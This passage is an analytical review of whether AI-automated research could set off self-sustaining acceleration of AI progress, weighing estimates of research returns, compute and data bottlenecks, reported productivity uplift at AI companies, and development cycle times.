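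Spending is no better as a measure of research input unless researchers correct it for prices. If a company doubles its research budget and pay rises by half, it can hire only a third more people. Bloom and his co-authors divided research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education, but a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. No suitable price index exists for AI companies, because they spend on both computing power, which gets cheaper quickly, and wages, which do not.

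Researchers sometimes can't define the relevant research effort. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light, but the decline depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not assemble figures for all of it. AI poses a similar problem because AI researchers depend on chips for their experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues propose combining the inputs according to their share of spending:

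g_R = (share of people × growth in people) + (share of chips × growth in chips)

with separate terms for chips that run experiments and chips that run AI assistants. The logic is that a company with a well-planned budget gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. If experiments take two-thirds of the budget, 1% more computing power for them should then add about 0.67% to research effort.

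Tadepalli considers a case in which computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, with staff making up the rest. Research effort then grows 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. With the same efficiency estimate, progress would slow down after full automation instead of speeding up.

The share of spending that goes to each input is largely unknown. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A hundredfold increase in an input that makes up 5% of spending raises total research effort by 26%. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out, partly because their efficiency rate came from an earlier period, and assumed that AI coding's share was still small. If it was not small, research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and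 the assumption of steady growth may no longer hold.

Even perfect records of staff and chips would not fully separate their contributions to progress, because both have grown together. The same data could mean that people made most of the discoveries, or that any competent team would have made them with enough experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Companies could more easily ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence, but collecting them would not disrupt any projects.

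### Whether past returns will last

Every estimate of r is an average over past years, when people did most of the research and models were below human level in many respects. Physical limits must eventually lower r, but Forethought, like Chalmers, doesn't expect those limits to lie just above human level. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, while developers were using close to 10^26 to train the largest models in early 2025. This suggests that training efficiency could improve at least a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, but it doesn't show how much research those doublings would take.

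A gradual decline in r could still leave time for a large acceleration. If r starts at 1.4 and falls by 5% with each doubling of efficiency, it stays above 1 for six doublings, a 64-fold gain. If r starts at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, a total fall of about 6% would end the acceleration.

Automation might also raise r. Copies of an AI could share everything they learn and coordinate better than people do, so Forethought expects them to duplicate less work. If λ rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and β stayed the same, r would rise by 29%. But copies of one model may think so alike that they pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ. Past data come from human researchers, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

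## Estimating how much a better model speeds up research

To predict whether progress will accelerate, forecasters need to know both r, the returns to research, and how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to research effort. The value of r, however precise, gives only the efficiency gain from a given increase in research effort. The threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles research effort. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 41%, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

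### More copies and smarter models

Developers can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model or to build a smarter one. More copies help when they can work on separate parts of the research at the same time. A smarter model can also do work that no number of copies of the old one could do.

METR tested how much extra spending on the same AI agents helps them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human labour on this problem costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. They had soon found the improvements within their ability, and more spending didn't enable them to find harder ones. These results come from a single run on one problem, so they illustrate the limit without measuring it.

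Cunningham and colleagues also give a formula for trading quality against copies:

effective AI labour = C^γ × K

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, which determines how many copies can work at once. C is capability, defined as e^ECI, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies C by about 2.7. γ is estimated at between 0.15 and 0.3. One extra ECI point therefore has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies, and ten points have the same effect as running 4.5 to 20 times as many. The range is wide because it combines two older studies that used different tasks and model generations. The formula also implies that enough copies of a weaker model can always match a better one, which is hard to reconcile with the NanoGPT result.

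### A threshold for each ECI point

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes, with everything else fixed. If 1% more research effort makes progress 0.7% faster, the elasticity of progress to research effort is 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two elasticities to find out whether AI can sustain an acceleration in its own progress while the number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed. It can if:

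r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The two elasticities together give the percentage increase in research effort that follows a 1% gain in efficiency. Multiplying this increase by r gives the further efficiency gain that the extra effort would eventually produce. If the result is more than 1%, each gain leads to a larger one, and growth speeds up.

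They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. They set the elasticity of capability to efficiency at 6.5 by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. At that value, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. The size of this elasticity has no significance of its own, because it depends on the choice of e^ECI as the measure of capability. With a different base, the two elasticities would change in opposite directions and their product would stay the same.

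The remaining elasticity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on whether a new model has this much effect, but they do a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold increase were a real gain in research effort, it would be only 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration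 requires.

This result depends on r as much as on the reported uplift. The table shows how much research effort would have had to rise over the same 16 points.

| r | Increase in research effort needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22-fold |
| 1 | 12-fold |
| 1.5 | 5.2-fold |
| 2 | 3.4-fold |

If r is above about 1.8, a true fourfold increase would have been enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Several published estimates of efficiency growth imply an r that high, so the calculation is only weak evidence that AI progress can't yet do this. The 6.5 figure is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in computing power does. That may be false if many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs.

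### What AI researchers report

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

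Research effort depends on chips for experiments as well as labour, so even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the gain in research effort. If labour and chips contribute equally, with research effort proportional to the square root of each, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort. A 9% gain in productivity per ECI point then becomes a gain of about 4% in research effort.

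Controlled trials avoid self-assessment, which can overstate the speedup, but they can understate it. Tadepalli left out a METR trial with 57 software developers because the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and did not report their time reliably. Developers who dislike doing certain tasks without AI tend to keep those tasks out of a trial, which then misses some of the largest gains.

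Reported gains have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported a 50% productivity gain. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 put the uplift at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in April. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about twelvefold, based on informal reports from Anthropic staff using the company's internal models. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

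Cunningham and colleagues also cite two more objective measures that have risen, both from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI makes long programs easy to write. The comparison of decisions is more relevant because it tests judgment as well as speed.

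The rise matters because the 9% is an average over 16 points, so it understates the recent return. If AI had added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the recent return would be 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect returns to keep increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

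### Working back from the pace of progress

Researchers can also infer uplift from how much a company's overall progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes this possible for Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

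The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's central estimate is about 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

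Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates the uplift in three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.
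2. New algorithms depend on both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months it might have to be about tenfold.

She means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate some of one another's work. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

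The tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because experts disagree widely about how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites Anthropic's view that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about fortyfold. The essay's own guess is that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. If Anthropic were right, a twelvefold uplift could not have doubled the pace, so probably either Anthropic overestimated the uplift needed or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR believes.

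Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as AI plausibly having made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

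Progress can cross this threshold without acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing, and its pace of progress could double once and then hold steady. If labour has become twelve times as productive and has an exponent of one half in research effort, that effort has risen about 3.5-fold. This is just enough over 16 ECI points if r is 2, but far less than the twelvefold increase needed if r is 1.

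### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's findings mostly concern tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Whether algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration depends only on narrow capabilities, so broad ones could lag behind, as Chalmers argued.

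A narrow acceleration would still affect the outside world. It could extend to much of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. It might also spread to other fields if AI researchers discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from far less data. Without such a discovery, takeoff could look fast when measured by algorithmic efficiency while AI remained close to human level at many other things.

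AI might also speed up only some kinds of algorithmic work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a temporary growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that part needs reduces the total from 100 units to 75, halving it again reduces the total to 62.5, and further improvements can never bring it below 50. Overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the other part. The spurt ends even sooner if the part AI can improve is already close to its physical limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

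### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

Tadepalli models the same problem by dividing research into tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. A model that writes better code with the same computing power counts as more efficient, not more capable, because he treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with less computing power.

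Research needs all the tasks, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. The number σ measures how easily tasks can replace each other. At σ = 0, the slowest task sets the pace of the whole project. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the economy. The table below applies his formula, with the research output of people working without AI set to 1.

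| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 75% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 23 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 35 | 367 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research just 5.9 times as productive, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In the top row, AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, and output stays at 2 because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more of the work.

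Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are r, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table's last row doubles when cumulative research doubles. His central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Nobody outside AI companies can observe the share of research tasks that AI can do, so he infers its growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. Above four hours, he assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and he estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.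 The full formula is:

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of the horizon, which is 1.93 a year if horizons double every 131 days. He puts s, the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power, at 0.46. The growth rate of research effort, g_R, is 0.86. With these values, better software alone would reduce the human share of research by about 69% a year.

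The central estimate depends heavily on k and σ. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's data that are longer than four hours and have measured human completion times. When he includes all tasks over an hour, k falls to 0.52, which reduces capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has nearly the same effect on returns. Either change alone leaves returns above 1, but together they reduce them to about 0.5. Nobody has directly measured σ for AI labour and human researchers.

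To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only capability returns did in another 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

Efficiency is the more likely of the two kinds of progress to hold back acceleration, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Its growth rate was also by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

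The model also leaves out the supply of chips for experiments, and it counts superhuman research judgment only as an efficiency gain. It assumes that the human share of the work can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If AI could never do the last 10% of tasks, the acceleration would eventually end, but by then research could be up to 367 times as productive as with people alone at σ = 0.61, or ten times at σ = 0. The acceleration could therefore still produce a fast takeoff before it ended.

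### The present and the long run

Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress probably can't yet sustain its own acceleration, while Tadepalli finds the evidence roughly evenly balanced on whether it could. Both can be right, because Cunningham and colleagues study AI's current effect on research, while Tadepalli studies the limit as AI technology keeps improving.

As AI does more of the research, each gain in its efficiency adds more to research effort. If people and AI can replace each other freely and r is 1.5, progress starts to accelerate once AI does more than two-thirds of the work.

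The long-run limit doesn't show when acceleration would begin. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress might slow down for years before AI did enough of the work to speed it up. But AI companies keep hiring and buying chips, which could get them through this stage much sooner. AI progress could also sustain its own acceleration for a while and then stop doing so, for example if it ran into tasks AI can't improve.

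Tadepalli also assumes that efficiency and time horizons will keep responding to research as they have recently. Cunningham and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the future, but their estimate may already be out of date because it uses reports from before METR's assessment.

### What AI companies could measure

The most useful missing number is how fast leading companies' internal cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Tadepalli has to estimate it from a few publicly available models. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to measure algorithmic gains at several scales. This would show how much of the progress depends on ever-larger training runs.

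A company could measure the effect of a better model by randomly assigning its researchers different generations of AI. Most trials compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they can't show how much another ECI point would help. A 15% difference between two neighbouring models would be hard to detect in a small trial. If the models were five points apart, the threshold for r = 1 would be 2.2 times as much research effort with the better model, which would be much easier to detect. The trial would have to measure completed research, because faster coding alone might not speed up research.

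Companies could also track which tasks AI does. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. The company has published only totals. If it published figures for each category over time, Tadepalli could measure how fast the human share of the work is shrinking instead of inferring it from time horizons, and could see whether some tasks remain entirely human while AI takes over others.

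Another useful figure is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company plans its budget well, multiplying this share by γ gives the elasticity of research effort to capability. Even with γ at 0.3, the top of its range, the share would have to exceed one half for the elasticity to reach the threshold of 0.154. No company publishes this share, though it would be less sensitive than details of training methods, which could help a competitor. Anthropic gave concern about helping competitors as its reason for the redactions in METR's assessment.

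## Allowing for inputs that do not grow with intelligence

A better AI model adds research labour, but developers also need chips to test ideas, data to train on and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. These inputs don't grow automatically when models improve. If one of them runs short, extra AI researchers may achieve little, however good they are.

### How well labour can replace experiments

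Economists describe a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli used it for substitution between research tasks, but here it describes substitution between labour and the computing power for experiments. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs substitute easily for each other when σ is above 1 and poorly when it is below 1.

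A common formula, with equal weights for computing power K and labour L, is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour and one unit of computing power for experiments, so its research effort is 1. AI then raises its labour to 100 units, while its computing power stays the same. If σ is 2 (so ρ is 0.5), research effort rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30, because the researchers make up for the lack of chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. If σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), research effort rises only to 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or just under 2, because most of the new ideas have to wait for chips.

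| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour | r needed for progress to keep accelerating at 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 101 |

The last column assumes that better algorithms increase AI labour but don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Before the laboratory adds any labour, r must exceed 2 in every row, because labour contributes only half of research effort. As the laboratory adds labour, the required r falls if labour can easily replace experiments and rises if it can't.

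The value of 0.83 comes from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where he uses it to set out the sceptics' argument. It implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit is still high, because if efficiency now doubles every six months, it could double every six days for a while.

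### What AI companies' spending suggests

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so they could see how strongly companies shifted towards it.

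Their answer depends on what researchers need computing power for. If they need only raw computing power, σ is estimated at 2.58, and acceleration eventually requires only that r exceed 1. If they need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments, and progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

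The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves, wages stay the same, and a company responds by using four times as much computing power per researcher. Halving the price has quadrupled the quantity, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest models also now take eight times as much computing power to train. An experiment at that size then costs four times as much as before, and each researcher runs half as many, so σ is 0.5 when counted in these experiments.

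There are reasons to doubt both estimates. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

The second estimate uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that companies used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If the number had been constant and σ were close to zero, companies would have gained almost nothing from a decade of hiring. More likely, the number of experiments grew and the data did not capture it. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

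### Whether experiments get cheaper too

Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and perhaps twice as many experiments of a given quality. If both double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, as it would without a bottleneck.

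This reply fails if researchers must always test ideas at nearly the size of the latest models. A method that halves the cost of training also halves the cost of an experiment, but a company that uses the savings to build a more capable model will need more demanding experiments too. The efficiency of experiments could also rise more slowly than that of AI labour. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, experiments would then slow progress.

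Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, list other ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers might find approaches that need less computing power, make some advances without experiments, or get better at predicting large results from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single improvement of this kind would speed up research only once, so the predictions would have to keep improving for research to keep accelerating. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but others appear only at large scale.

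### The case for running experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an Epoch AI essay, that better statistics on past progress won't settle the dispute. Measures of research effort miss ideas from other fields. For example, transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a type of connection inspired by computer vision research. Also, Jones's law was developed for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, and it may not hold when research grows a thousandfold.

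Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, but they think computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is 1, that would give labour an exponent of only one third. With a fixed stock of chips, the effective return would then fall to 0.63, which is too low for acceleration. Even the top of their range, 3.21, would fall to 1.07.

Ho and Whitfill propose a randomised trial that varies researchers' computing budgets. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. They concede that only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

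In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial among the evidence they wanted. They suggest a cheaper version with AI agents in place of human researchers. METR's NanoGPT experiment came close to this, since it varied how much agents could spend. But the budget covered both the agents and their experiments, so the results can't show whether labour or computing power was the constraint.

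### Algorithms that need large models

There is better evidence on whether methods work equally well at every scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

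They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger models, gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

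Including smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of those doublings. Everything else together gives a 2.6-fold gain, or about 1.1-fold a year, which matches the lowest of Tadepalli's measures of efficiency.

The extrapolation is very long. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the training budgets of 2023 were around a million times larger than those at the start of the fitted range. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. But the experiments directly measured the growing gap between the two designs, and the two changes still explain most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale is 25% larger or smaller.

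This is a problem for estimates of r, because the growth rate of efficiency depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models with a design that is twice as efficient as a standard Transformer at every size. The series' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% each year, but only because the models get larger, while its efficiency relative to a standard Transformer doesn't grow at all.

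Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They would also make good methods harder to discover, since a method that transforms large models may look unimpressive in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where T is the computing power for training:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T stays at 100, capability rises with algorithmic efficiency A until A reaches 100, and then stops at 10,000.

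However, they also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because developers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suited larger models. If their stock of chips were fixed, developers would have reason to look for methods that suited it, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Data and tasks that need people

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Some of this data can be replaced by problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has many tasks of this kind, so a data shortage may slow takeoff less than it slows progress in fields like biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

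Tasks that only people can do limit progress in the way Tadepalli's model describes. Chan and colleagues note that there is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress on the rest.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and non-profits.

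Participants mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Some saw the shortage as an engineering problem that companies would solve, and others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

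Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

The interviews provide a useful list of possible bottlenecks, but they don't show which is most serious. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal contacts. One researcher developed the categories, and no one independently checked them. The interviews also took place before most of the gains that AI companies reported in 2026.

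### When better AI pays for more chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but better AI earns money that can buy more of them. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study such linked feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues explain the paper's method.

Two loops can produce acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip production by 0.5%, while 1% more chips speeds up chip production by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Growth in either one alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. But when software and chips both rise by 1%, software progress and chip production each speed up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. For any number of inputs, Davidson and his co-authors put these effects in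 a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the loops together amplify growth. Progress accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

Chan and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues simplify the condition to a sum of three loops. Better AI improves algorithms, pays for more training, and pays for more chips to do research with. The sum must exceed 1. Their figures from the previous section give the first loop a strength of at most 0.56. If b is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability increases a company's budget, and computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort, the condition becomes:

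0.56 + 6.5 × b + 6.5 × b × ⅔ > 1

This requires b above 0.04, so each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the budget by about 4%. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the budget would have to rise 1.9-fold, or 2.9-fold if the first loop is only half as strong.

Increases of this size are plausible, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Progress might therefore sustain its own acceleration through sales and software together, even if software alone is not enough. But some of the revenue would have come without better models, and most of the money for chips still comes from investors. The calculation also assumes that companies can buy more chips without driving up the price.

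The same loop could run through the whole economy, but there is little sign of it yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

### How fast computing power is growing

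The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If experiments are the bottleneck, the extra agents will help less than the 4.6-fold growth suggests.

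Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Much of the world's supply still belongs to others. Anthropic's spending on computing power is also growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

With growth like this, even a severe bottleneck would not stop progress. Suppose AI labour is so plentiful that research effort rises only in proportion to the computing power for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing r times as fast as that computing power. The table shows how long efficiency would take to rise 1,000-fold.

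| Yearly growth in computing power for experiments | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 8.5 years |
| 2.6-fold | 7.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 4-fold | 5 years | 2.5 years |

A bottleneck of this kind would rule out a 1,000-fold gain within months, but not within a few years. Progress would be slower if experiments had to grow along with the largest models, because some of the new chips would be used to make each experiment bigger.

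The fastest rates in the table may not last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep building at the same pace. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

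## Allowing for the time each generation takes to build

Even a company with unlimited chips and data has to wait for each new model, because a better AI can't help with research until developers have designed, trained and tested it. The power law leaves out this wait, as if every gain in capability sped up research immediately.

### Smooth growth and growth in cycles

Ord compares AI development to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound from the speaker, which plays it back louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the sound well enough. Cycles of AI development can last months or years, and a smooth equation can then be badly wrong.

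Suppose capability starts at 1 and its yearly rate of improvement equals the square of its current level, which is the power law with p = 2. The table compares smooth growth with growth in which each system only helps to build the next, and new systems arrive at fixed intervals.

| | Capability after one year | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | Infinite | 12 months |
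| A new system every month | 6.9 | 17 months |
| A new system every year | 2 | 4 years |

If a new system is built each year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but capability never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any future date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule that gives finite gains, however steeply they rise.

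### What infinity requires

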